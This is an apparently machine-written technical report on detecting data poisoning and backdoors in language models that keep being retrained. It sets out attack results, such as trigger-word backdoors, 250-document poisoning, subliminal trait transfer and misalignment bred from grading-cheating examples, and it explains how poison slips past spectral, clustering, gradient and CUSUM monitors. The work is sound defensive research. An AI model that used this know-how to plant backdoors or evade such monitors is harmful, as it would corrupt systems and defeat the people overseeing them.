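# Continuous monitoring of training data and model updates for poisoning

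## How poisoning enters a system that keeps changing

Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting the material a machine-learning model learns from so that the model behaves as an attacker wants. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. Training runs the model over huge amounts of text and adjusts the weights until its predictions improve. Someone who can change the text can therefore change the model without touching the computers it runs on. Poisoning also includes tampering with the weights directly, as when a supplier hands over a doctored model.

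The first known poisoning attack dates from 2006 and targeted software that wrote signatures for recognising computer worms, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025). Some poisoning degrades a model's overall performance, and victims usually notice because its accuracy falls. Other poisoning changes the model's behaviour only on a few inputs or topics and leaves general performance intact, so accuracy figures are little help in detecting it.

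Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) give a mild example of poisoning in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They trained small language models on web text that included a small share of invented comments, each praising one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, their largest model favoured the praised company in 71.5% of test cases, averaged over three such pairs, compared with 52.5% for a clean model of the same size.

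That bias appears whenever anyone asks about cars. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, which can be a word, a pattern or a topic. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) produced a model that usually answered in German if the user's message contained the trigger, the name Michael, and in English otherwise. A tester who never wrote "Michael" would see a normal English-speaking assistant.

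### The cycle and its entry points

Developers usually keep updating a model after they release it. They collect data, filter out what looks useless, train on the rest, test the result and release it. They repeat the process as circumstances change, users complain and new data accumulates. Training usually has two phases. Developers first pretrain the model on a vast body of general text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of chosen examples to turn it into an assistant.

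Some models are updated very quickly. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions with its coding model, Composer. It turns users' reactions into reward signals, adjusts the weights, runs a suite of tests, and releases the new version if the results are good. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the whole loop takes about five hours.

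| Stage | Who can add something | Where a monitor can stand |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Anyone who can post on a page that a crawler visits; sellers of datasets | At the intake, on each data addition |
| Filtering | Anyone who can alter stored data | On what is about to enter the training set |
| Training | Contractors who write fine-tuning examples; suppliers of a base model | On the difference between the old weights and the new |
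| Testing | Mostly insiders | On the behaviour of the new version beside that of the last one |
| Release and use | Users, through their conversations and ratings | On live behaviour, and on feedback before it returns to training |

An outsider can plant poisoned text in training data without access to the developer, because most pretraining text comes from crawls of the public web and many web pages publish whatever their visitors write. Graf and colleagues estimated how often an outsider's comment would end up in a training set, simulating the comments to avoid posting on live sites. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. An inserted comment survived the step that reduces a page to plain text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the survivors then passed the filters for form, language and quality. A comment would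 therefore reach the training set from about 0.13% of crawled pages (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055). That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, the open dataset whose filters they used, which is 0.067%.

The estimate rests on a single set of filters and may be too high, because websites can block automated comments in ways that an archived page does not show. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the training set would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which site owners might notice. The filters offer little protection, because they score whole documents for quality and were not designed to detect attacks. However, the same analysis found that text in automated advertisements almost never enters the training set, because the crawler's copy of the page does not contain it.

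Users contribute training data whenever a developer trains on what they submit. The real attacks that NIST lists all used this route. In 2016 people on Twitter corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day, and Microsoft took it down. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter. Others submitted near-copies of a piece of ransomware to the malware-checking service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify the whole family. In each case the attackers started after the model's release and relied on its developers to keep updating it. Three old incidents are not many, and NIST adds that poisoning is hard to carry out in practice because it requires some control over training. But a system that keeps learning from its users continually gives them a little of that control.

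A model may already be poisoned when a supplier delivers it. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) acted as a dishonest publisher and fine-tuned open models to carry a hidden behaviour. Averaged over 18 standard benchmarks, the poisoned versions of their larger model scored within a point of the original, so a customer choosing by benchmark would have had no reason to reject them. Companies commonly build on someone else's model. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2*, for example, that Composer 2 started from the open model Kimi K2.5. A product built this way has at least three places to watch: the supplier's training, the company's own additions and the users' sessions.

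*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and other American and allied agencies, advises customers to ask suppliers to certify that their models contain no known compromised data. This certification doesn't rule out compromised data that an honest supplier has failed to find.

### Why one audit is not enough

An expert review of the data and model before release covers only the version reviewed. A developer who updates the model every five hours could replace it about thirty times in a week. NSA guidance therefore calls for verification and validation each time new data or user feedback enters the model, and for holding that data to the same security standards as the original training data.

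Poison can also arrive in parts that each pass inspection. Clarke and colleagues told a copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, and had it write lists of numbers in reply to a user named Michael. None of the lists contained a German word, but a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the trait isn't visible there, provided both started from the same weights. A fresh copy fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, which the ordinary model had written for users with other names or none, the copy answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps did not reproduce the effect.

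Their explanation is a matter of credit assignment. In the poisoned lists the task (continuing a series of numbers) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so nothing in the data shows which of them goes with German, and training leans towards the task. The clean lists contain the same task without the trait, and that pushes the association onto the name. In their simplified regression model, the fraction L of the trait that appears on triggered prompts is

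L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to about 76%.

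Those constants were chosen to illustrate the shape of the curve, and nearly all the experiments used two small language models, so the numbers should not be generalized far. The effect also has limits. Gemma-3-4b-it, the other model, learned the German habit from poisoned data alone once it had about 50,000 examples. Still, the effect makes auditing harder. A reviewer can train a model on an incoming batch, find no backdoor, and accept the batch. The backdoor can then appear when the developer later retrains on that batch together with clean data of the same kind. A useful test would have to include the data the batch will be combined with, some of which may not exist yet.

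Poisoned documents stay as the attacker wrote them while detection methods improve, so a developer can recheck old data with a better detector. Anthropic, the AI company that took part in the study described next, calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker commits first and the defender inspects afterwards. That seems right for any one batch. In a stream of batches, however, the attacker can try again every cycle and adjust to whatever seems to have got through. A developer who audits data only when it arrives gives up the advantage of checking it again with better detectors.

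### A near-constant number of documents

Earlier work on pretraining poisoning assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. Under that assumption, large models are fairly safe, because no one could plausibly plant 0.1% of their training text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the size of the models and their training datasets.

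The researchers trained models from scratch at four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the individual weights). They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the text. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models.

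The researchers used a harmless backdoor: the model should produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. To measure its effect, they compared the perplexity of the model's output on 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. Perplexity is roughly how unpredictable a text is, token by token, and an increase of more than 50 already meant the writing was visibly damaged.

The backdoor did not take hold with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it took hold at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. The backdoor took hold in the largest model even though it trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest.

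Souly and colleagues also trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data between 0.1% and 5%, and the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, whatever the share. How they spread these examples over the training batches mattered little, except that the attack needed more of them when they were packed very densely. In fine-tuning, a stage where developers often rely on outside contractors for data, they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, and this too made hardly any difference. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive learning steps on poisoned material. Clean text in between presumably does little to undo those steps, since it almost never contains the trigger. But when the researchers continued training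 Pythia on clean data only, the German backdoor slowly weakened.

The figure of 250 applies to a simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and the study did not test whether such a backdoor survives the later training that produces a finished assistant. Work from 2026 partly fills these gaps. Pallakonda and colleagues used fine-tuning to install a more complicated behaviour. Across 161 runs, it never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, showed that a pretraining backdoor can survive clean later training in models of up to 4 billion parameters, although with only 2,500 poisoned documents it fired on 1.4% of prompts. Clean fine-tuning mostly removed the company preferences that Graf and colleagues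 planted, reducing a shift of 19 percentage points to 2.6 in their largest model. The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs therefore depends a good deal on the behaviour. For a given behaviour, there seems to be fairly solid evidence that this number does not grow in proportion to the dataset.

If an attacker needs a fixed number of documents, n, and the dataset holds N, the poisoned share is n/N. Developers keep increasing N, so this share shrinks and the poison becomes harder for a monitor to find, even if the attacker does nothing to hide it.

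### An assistant retrained every week

Suppose a developer retrains an assistant weekly on 10 million new documents, and 250 of one week's documents are poisoned. The base rate, meaning the share of items that are poisoned, is 0.0025%, or one document in 40,000. It is unclear whether 250 would be enough to plant anything in this assistant, since weekly retraining differs from pretraining from scratch. Most weeks presumably have no poisoned documents, but the developer cannot know which weeks those are.

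Reading a random sample each week is an unreliable way to find 250 poisoned documents among 10 million. A sample of 10,000 has about a 22% chance of including at least one. To raise that chance to 95%, a team would have to read about 120,000 documents every week, and would still have to recognise the poison on sight. Averages over the whole intake are no better, because 250 documents barely move them, and ordinary drift, the week-to-week change in what people write about, moves them far more. If the same 250 documents arrived evenly over fifty weeks, they would make up only one in two million of each week's documents.

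That leaves software that examines every document. Even with a tiny false-alarm rate, it will flag many of the 9,999,750 clean ones.

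## Screening new data before it is used

Screening means testing new data before anyone is allowed to train on it. A screening test typically scores each document or batch and flags it if the score crosses a threshold. The test's detection rate is the share of poisoned items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean items it flags. Changing the threshold to flag more items raises both rates, so neither means much without the other.

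| Test | Input | Computation | What it flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the baseline | New items and a record of normal ones | How far each new item lies from the normal ones | Items that lie far out |
| Spectral signatures | A model trained on the suspect data | The direction in which its internal representations vary most | Items far along that direction |
| Activation clustering | A model trained on the suspect data | A split of its representations into two groups | A group that is small or clearly separate |
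| Rejection on negative impact | A trusted training set and a trusted test set | Accuracy with and without the new item | Items that lower accuracy |
| Agreement among models | Several models trained on trusted data | One verdict from each model | Items on which the models disagree |
| Reading the text | The text and a description of what is unwanted | A score from a rule set, a classifier or a language model | Items that match the description |

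### Distance from the baseline

The baseline is a record of what normal data looks like. To compare a text with it, a monitor first computes an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that comes out similar for similar texts. If μ is the average embedding in the baseline and Σ is the matrix that describes how normal embeddings vary around it, a common score for a new embedding x is the Mahalanobis distance d:

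d(x)² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

This is roughly the number of standard deviations between x and the average. Even a small difference from the average gives a large value in a direction where normal texts hardly vary. Another version compares an item with its nearest neighbours. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) mentions such a defence for labelled images, in which an image is suspect if most of the images most similar to it have a different label.

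Screening for unusual data often flags harmless material and misses poison. The first pages about a new product differ greatly from any baseline, while the invented comments about cars that Graf and colleagues planted looked much like other comments. Telling an attack from ordinary change usually takes tests that follow the data over time. The baseline may also contain poison. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues note in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) that an earlier outlier test became much less effective when the defender had no trusted clean data to build it on.

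Screening results depend heavily on which numbers the monitor compares. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), Tran, Li and Mądry could not separate 5,000 clean photographs from 500 poisoned ones by their raw pixels. Representations inside a trained network, meaning the activity of one of its later layers, separated them better, but the two groups still overlapped a lot in the overall size of their representations.

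### Spectral signatures and activation clustering

Tran and colleagues trained a network on the suspect data to make the poison easier to detect. A trigger may be a single pixel, but it predicts the attacker's label very well, so the network learns to represent it strongly.

Their method handles one label at a time. Let r_i be the network's representation of item i, and let m be the average over all items with that label. The monitor finds the direction v, a vector of length one, along which the differences r_i − m vary most. Each item's outlier score is then

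τ_i = ((r_i − m) · v)²

The monitor removes the highest-scoring items from each label and retrains the model from scratch. It removes 1.5 times as many items as the defender expects to be poisoned at most. If the defender allows for 5% poison, every label loses 7.5% of its items, including labels that contain no poison.

The reason this can work lies in how two mixed groups vary. Suppose a share ε of the items is poisoned, and Δ is the difference between the average clean representation and the average poisoned one. The covariance matrix of the mixture is

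Σ_mix = (1 − ε) Σ_clean + ε Σ_poison + ε(1 − ε) ΔΔᵀ

The first two terms are the variation within each group. Let σ² be the largest variance of either group in any direction. The last term comes from the gap between the groups and adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance along the line that joins their averages. If this is large enough compared with σ², v must point roughly along that line, and the poisoned items get high scores. Tran and colleagues prove that if ‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε, there is a threshold with less than a fraction ε of the clean items scoring above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned items scoring below it.

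The method was tested on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels, after 250 or 500 poisoned images were added to one label. In most runs, the removal step left at most a few poisoned images, but in the worst case 57 of 250 remained. After retraining, the trigger worked about as rarely as it did on a model trained without poisoned images.

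However, the condition requires a larger gap between the averages when ε is smaller. With 5% poison, the gap has to be about 11 times σ. In the example of the weekly assistant, where 250 of 10 million documents are poisoned, it has to be about 490 times σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and its constant is loose, so the method may work with smaller gaps. Still, the condition suggests that a monitor should test each source separately. If all 250 documents come from one supplier who delivered 5,000, they make up 5% of that supplier's batch. Testing each source separately doesn't help when the poison is spread across many sources.

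Activation clustering, Chen and colleagues' method, uses the fact that a poisoned network can give two images the same label for different reasons. It may label one sign a speed limit because of the number printed on it, and a stop sign a speed limit because someone has stuck a note to it. The monitor records the activity of the network's last hidden layer for every item, sorts the records by label and compresses them to a few dimensions. It then uses k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of groups, to split each label's records into two groups. In experiments with handwritten digits, road signs and film reviews, poisoned items landed in a different group from the clean ones over 99% of the time.

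K-means returns two groups even when all the data is clean, so the monitor must check whether either group is poison. Comparing the groups' sizes takes the least computation. Clean data tended to split roughly in half, while poison formed a small group. The monitor can also compute a silhouette score, which measures how distinctly the two groups separate. The check that takes the most computation is to retrain without the suspect group and have the new model label it. If the suspect images are labeled as speed limits but the new model classifies most of them as stop signs, the group is probably poison.

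Both methods have done much worse in later tests. The 2021 survey noted that the groups do not separate well when the trigger is a single pixel. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) retested both methods on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned. Clustering found none of the poison. The spectral score ranked a poisoned image above a clean one 54.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the paper has no explanation for this. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026) found that attacks on spoken commands still succeeded more than 99% of the time after filtering with either method.

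Poison without a trigger is even harder to detect. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025), Improta fine-tuned three small code-writing models on data in which some secure programs had been replaced with working versions that contained a security flaw. The requests paired with the programs were unchanged, so training had no distinctive feature to amplify. With 5% of the data poisoned, the spectral score caught at best 28% of the flawed programs, and 86% of what it flagged was clean. On data with no poison, it still flagged 10% of the items, and one version of clustering flagged 61%.

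### Scoring each example by its gradient

A newer method avoids comparing items with each other. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, compute the gradient of each fine-tuning example, which is the change to the weights that training on that example alone would push for. They use only the gradient of the model's final layer, which is a large matrix, and extract its 16 largest singular values. These measure how strongly the matrix acts along its main directions. Dividing each value by their sum gives shares p_1 to p_16, and the score is their normalized entropy:

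H = −(Σ p_j log p_j) / log 16

H is near 0 when one direction dominates and near 1 when the gradient spreads evenly over all 16. Zhao and colleagues argue that a clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does, while a poisoned example also has to teach a link between the trigger and the attacker's text, which spreads the gradient over more directions. The monitor plots the scores of the whole dataset and sets its threshold in the valley between the low and high peaks, or at 0.7 if there is no clear valley.

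The experiments covered four types of backdoor on four question-answering datasets, with Llama-2-7B as the model and 10% of the data poisoned. The method caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations. On FreebaseQA almost everything it flagged was poisoned, but on WebQA more than 40% of the flagged examples were clean, which is roughly 9% of all the clean data. Scoring took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, so 10 million similar examples would take between 55 and 140 hours on one machine.

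These results are much better than those of the older methods on text, but the poison was fairly conspicuous. Every poisoned answer included the same kind of invitation to click on a link, and the smallest share of poison they tested was 1%, which is 400 times the share in the weekly example. The method also depends on the poison changing the answers in a way that shows up in the gradient, and it is unclear whether Improta's subtly flawed programs would do so.

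### Training with and without the addition

Rejection on negative impact measures the damage directly. The monitor keeps a trusted training set T and a trusted test set. For each new item x, it trains one model on T and another on T plus x, and calculates

impact(x) = accuracy(T) − accuracy(T + x)

One screening method rejects a new item if adding it to the training data lowers accuracy by more than adding a typical clean item would. Nelson and others proposed this in 2009, and it suited models that retrain in seconds, such as the spam filters of the time. Chen and colleagues rejected it for deep networks, partly because the number of training runs grows with the number of items. The weekly assistant would need about 10 million runs. They also pointed out that the defender's test data doesn't contain the trigger, so a working backdoor leaves accuracy unchanged.

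Another difficulty is that a monitor that tested the effect of each document separately would pass all the poisoned ones. Even 100 poisoned documents had no visible effect in experiments by Souly and colleagues, so a single one presumably does almost nothing.

Testing whole batches solves the compute problem, since each batch needs only a run or two. The monitor can also compare how the two models behave on a wide range of prompts, not just their accuracy. This seems more useful for a language model, although it still works only if some of the prompts happen to trigger the backdoor.

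### Agreement among models: a malware feed

A monitor can also run each item through several models and hold back any that gets conflicting results. This works best if the models have different weaknesses and none was trained on the data being tested. Antivirus companies could use such a filter because they retrain their detectors on a constant stream of files from outside. By one estimate, 560,000 new malware samples appear every day.

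Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, simulated this kind of feed. They used 40% of their data to train a detector that sorts Windows programs into malicious and benign, 20% as the incoming feed, 20% to train the filter, and 20% for the final test. To simulate the attack, they added material copied from benign programs to working malware, making two small additions to each file in the light version and sixteen in the heavy version. They then retrained the detector with the altered files labelled as benign.

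| Training data | Share of poison | Malware caught | False positive rate | Threshold | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before poisoning | 0% | 94.7% | 3.2% | 0.597 | 0.992 |
| With lightly altered files | 2.85% | 86.0% | 0.9% | 0.794 | 0.992 |
| With heavily altered files | 6.73% | 93.1% | 2.0% | 0.700 | 0.992 |

The lightly altered files caused most of the damage to the detector. They made up only 2.85% of the data, but recall (the share of malware the detector caught) fell from 0.947 to 0.860, so the share it missed rose from about 5% to 14%.

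The last two columns suggest that the detector could still tell the files apart but that its threshold had risen. ROC AUC, the chance that the detector scores a random malicious file higher than a random benign one, hardly changed, while alarms of every kind fell, including false ones. The threshold probably rose because Dolejš and colleagues tuned the detector to keep false alarms low, and flagging malware labelled benign counts as a false alarm. Lightly altered malware would have the strongest effect because it still looks like malware. The researchers themselves attribute the effect to these files lying closer to the detector's decision boundary. Either way, the wrong labels caused the problem, because the same files did no harm when labelled correctly. If the threshold explanation is right, a defender could avoid much of the loss by setting the threshold on trusted data.

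The filter combined three models, which examined a file's byte distribution, its text strings and libraries, and its structure. A file could enter the training set only if all three models agreed on it. The filter stopped 95.6% of the heavily altered files, and nearly all of these could be caught by the structural model, which stopped 94.2% on its own. The other two caught 25.0% and 18.4%. The filter also rejected 15.5% of the clean data, which would be about 1.5 million documents in the weekly example.

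The 95.6% figure applies to the heavily altered files, which lowered recall by less than two percentage points. Dolejš and colleagues give no such figure for the lightly altered files, though they describe changes of that type as highly detectable by the structural model. The evaluation used a reduced set of 12,500 files and a single round of poisoning, whereas an attacker on a real feed could send new files every day and learn from what happened to the previous ones.

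### Software that reads the text

Some harm is visible in the data itself, so software can search for it. Improta ran Semgrep, a program that checks code against a list of known unsafe patterns, on the same poisoned training sets. When the data contained 60 flawed programs, Semgrep caught 35 and wrongly flagged 80 clean ones. On a clean set of 1,200 programs, it flagged 91. These results are modest but better than those of spectral signatures and clustering, and Semgrep doesn't require training a model first. The absence of a trigger did not affect its results because its rules describe the security flaws themselves.

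Few kinds of harm can be screened for with ready-made rules. For ordinary text, a developer can train a classifier on examples of good and bad documents, or describe the problem in words and have a language model score each document. The language model is more flexible and can give reasons that a reviewer can check, but it is slower, and the text it reads may contain instructions written to mislead it. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) concludes that language models used this way may stop simpler attacks, but that no defence working on the data alone is reliable against sophisticated ones.

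### Why judging each addition alone can fail

All these tests examine an item or a batch as it arrives, so they can miss poison that works only when combined with clean data, as in the experiments with German and the name Michael. Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits, where it is easier to follow.

In one experiment, researchers added a white patch to the corner of 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. They trained a network on these together with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they then added the patch to new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified only 9.8% of them as 7. This rose to 60.5% when they repeated the training with 9,000 extra images of 0 to 4, all correctly labelled and without the patch. Because the extra images paired the same digits with their correct labels, only the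 patch could explain the label 7. No screening test could reasonably have rejected any of those 9,000 images.

A similar experiment used examples of an assistant cheating on how its work is graded. Each example included a special instruction that told the assistant only to pass the grading script. Under that instruction, a model trained on these examples alone gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions, up from 4.3% before training. The rate reached 15.7% when the cheating examples made up 20% of the data and the rest was ordinary answers to similar tasks. With the normal instruction, it stayed at 4.5%.

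The result of a test that mixes a new batch with clean data depends on which clean data is used and in what proportion. In this experiment the rate was 9.7% when the clean part consisted of general instructions and 6.0% when it consisted of maths problems. The backdoor tended to be stronger when the clean data was closer to the poison in task and format. In a set of 30,000 examples from the German experiment, the backdoor was strongest when 30% were poisoned and absent when all of them were. One practical approach is to pair each new batch with the most similar data already in the training set and test several proportions.

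Developers may also be able to remove the feature that becomes the trigger. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the names from all the prompts, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. They suggest that, before mixing data from several sources, developers remove templates and tags that identify the source, but they have not tested this as a defence. Removing such features would presumably not help against a trigger that is part of the subject matter.

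The number lists in the German experiment passed on a habit that no reviewer could have seen in them. Cloud and others named this subliminal learning in 2025. They told a model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, removed anything that referred to the trait, and fine-tuned another copy of the model on the rest. The copy named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misalignment also passed between models in this way.

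Ordinary sentences can also carry a trait. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had a model with a preference for dolphins rephrase sentences on unrelated subjects. A language model discarded every version that strayed from the original meaning, a keyword filter removed any mention of the trait, and a second language model checked samples of the rest. A model fine-tuned on the remaining sentences chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than one trained on rephrasings from a neutral model. The effect was almost as large when the sentences insulted dolphins, but it varied between animals and was not statistically significant for owls. Blocking words does not solve the problem either. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) excluded a standard list of offensive terms from training, and the student model still became much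 more likely to produce five of them.

Researchers disagree about how general subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) consider it fragile in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect vanished when they trained all the weights and mostly vanished when the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, differed between training and testing.

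Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model. They also found transfer, though usually weak, between models that had started from different weights, which earlier work had suggested was impossible. When the two models were identical, 97% of training runs produced a stronger preference than any control run, with a median gain of 35 percentage points among those runs. When the starting weights and the order of the data both differed, 19% did, and the median gain was under one point. The risk therefore seems greatest when a developer fine-tunes a model on the output of a closely related model, which is common. Nief and colleagues' findings are only partly reassuring, because LoRA is also common.

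A batch of data can have a measurable statistical bias even if every item in it looks normal. Tang and colleagues replaced a biased model's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. This preserved between 40% and 92% of the effect in the small models, but only 5% to 36% in a larger family of models. Comparing a batch with the output of a clean copy of the model that wrote it might reveal the bias, but this requires knowing which model that was. Gisler and colleagues recommend tracking where data came from and testing the model that produced it. Changes to training may also help. A modified fine-tuning method in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) substantially reduced the transfer while keeping much of the improvement on the intended task.

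The problem extends beyond favourite animals. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### Stores that a model reads at run time

Some new data can affect a model's answers without any training. A retrieval database is a collection of documents that a system searches when a user asks a question, adding the best matches to the model's prompt. Agent memory is a set of notes that an AI agent saves during one task and reads during later ones. A new entry in either can change the next answer. An attacker needs only one document, rather than hundreds, if the search returns it for the right question.

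New entries have to stay in quarantine, where the system can't search them, until the monitor has checked them. Even a short delay can be a nuisance, since an agent may need a note it wrote a minute ago and a news service needs articles the day they come out. A reasonable compromise is to run quick tests on every entry and slower ones only on entries from unfamiliar sources.

Distance from the baseline is a convenient quick test for retrieval databases because they usually already store an embedding of every entry. Spectral signatures transfer less well, because the original method relied on a network that had trained on the poison and learned to represent the trigger strongly. *From Theory to Practice* (2025) describes a spectral filter for examples that a model reads in its prompt, in a study of health discussions on social media. The filter embeds each example with a small general-purpose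 language model and looks for outliers along the main directions of variation. That model has not trained on the poison, so the poison may not stand out.

Rejection on negative impact, on the other hand, becomes practical because it no longer requires retraining. The monitor can put the same questions to the system with and without the new entry and compare the answers. The questions have to be close to the subject of the entry, or the search won't return it. The test can still miss an entry that does harm only in combination with another one, for much the same reason that testing batches separately can miss a backdoor.

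Reading the text should also work better on these stores than on training data. To mislead a model through its prompt, an entry generally has to contain a false claim or an instruction, and a language model can look for both. For example, an instruction addressed to an AI system would be suspicious in a product manual. Agent memory is harder to screen because the agent writes the notes itself. If it summarises a malicious web page, the summary may repeat a false claim in the agent's own words and leave out where the claim came from. Each note should therefore include its source. If an entry turns out to be malicious, the operator can delete it so that later searches won't return it, but will also need to delete any notes the agent has based on it.

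## Telling poisoning from ordinary change in a data stream

A screening test scores each item or batch separately, so an attacker can get past it by keeping every score just below the threshold. A monitor that adds up the scores over time can detect changes too small to show in any single score. For example, a supplier's documents might lie slightly further from the baseline than usual for one hour by chance, but a hundred such hours in a row are unlikely to be chance.

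Suppose the monitor computes one number per hour, such as the average distance of that hour's documents from the baseline. It subtracts the usual average and divides by the usual standard deviation, so that in normal hours the result, x, averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1. At some unknown hour, the average of x rises to δ. The alarm should come soon after that hour and rarely before it.

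### Adding up weak evidence

The standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It compares how well two distributions explain each new value: q_0, the distribution in normal hours, and q_1, the distribution after the change. The log-likelihood ratio is

ℓ_t = log( q_1(x_t) / q_0(x_t) )

It is positive when q_1 explains the value better and negative when q_0 does. If x follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 both before and after the change, the ratio simplifies to

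ℓ_t = δ·x_t − δ²/2

If the operator knew that the change began at hour j, the evidence for it at hour t would be the sum of the ratios from ℓ_j to ℓ_t. Since nobody knows j, CUSUM uses the starting hour that gives the largest sum. It doesn't have to recompute every sum to find this. Once a running total falls below zero, leaving out the hours that produced it always gives a larger sum, so the monitor can set the total back to zero and carry on:

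S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ℓ_t), with S_0 = 0

The monitor raises an alarm when the running total S_t reaches a threshold h. For example, if the monitor is tuned to a shift of δ = 0.5, three hours with values of 1.2, −0.3 and 0.8 bring the total to 0.475, then 0.2, then 0.475. A fourth hour with a value of −1.5 resets it to zero. With a threshold of about 7, a single hour could raise the alarm on its own only if its value were more than 14 standard deviations above normal, but a few days of slightly high values can easily raise it.

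The reset matters because the total tends to fall in normal hours. Without the reset, a quiet year would leave the total far below zero, and evidence of a real change would first have to bring it back up to zero.

### Time to false alarm and detection delay

Two averages describe how well such a monitor works. The time to false alarm, γ, is how long it runs on clean data before it raises an alarm. The detection delay is how long it takes to raise an alarm after poisoning starts. A higher alarm threshold lengthens both.

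How they trade off depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is the average value of ℓ_t after the change. In words, it is the amount of evidence that one hour of changed data supplies on average. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. After the change the total climbs by about D per hour, so it needs roughly h/D hours to reach the threshold. On clean data, a sum that starts at a given hour has at most a chance of e^−h of ever reaching h. False alarms therefore become exponentially rarer as h rises, and the h needed for a given γ grows only like log γ. Putting the two together gives

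delay ≈ log γ / D

Gary Lorden proved that for large γ this is the best worst-case delay any detector can achieve, and George Moustakides later showed that CUSUM is exactly optimal by the same standard. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, review both results and also give more precise formulas for small shifts:

γ ≈ (e^h − h − 1) / D

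delay ≈ (e^−h + h − 1) / D

For a bell curve whose average shifts by δ standard deviations, D = δ²/2. Engineers had long used these formulas as approximations. Ramtin and colleagues proved that they become exact in the limit as γ grows and the shift shrinks towards zero, under conditions that the bell curve meets.

Suppose the operator accepts one false alarm every 10,000 hours, or about 14 months. For a shift of 0.5, D is 0.125, so e^h − h − 1 must equal 1,250. That gives h ≈ 7.14 and a delay of about 49 hours. For a shift of 0.1, D is 0.005, so e^h − h − 1 must equal 50. That gives h ≈ 4.01 and a delay of about 605 hours, or 25 days. An assistant on a weekly training schedule would be retrained three or four times in that period.

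| With γ = 10,000 hours | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence per hour, D | 0.125 | 0.005 |
| Threshold, h | 7.14 | 4.01 |
| Delay of a CUSUM tuned to this shift | 49 hours | 605 hours |
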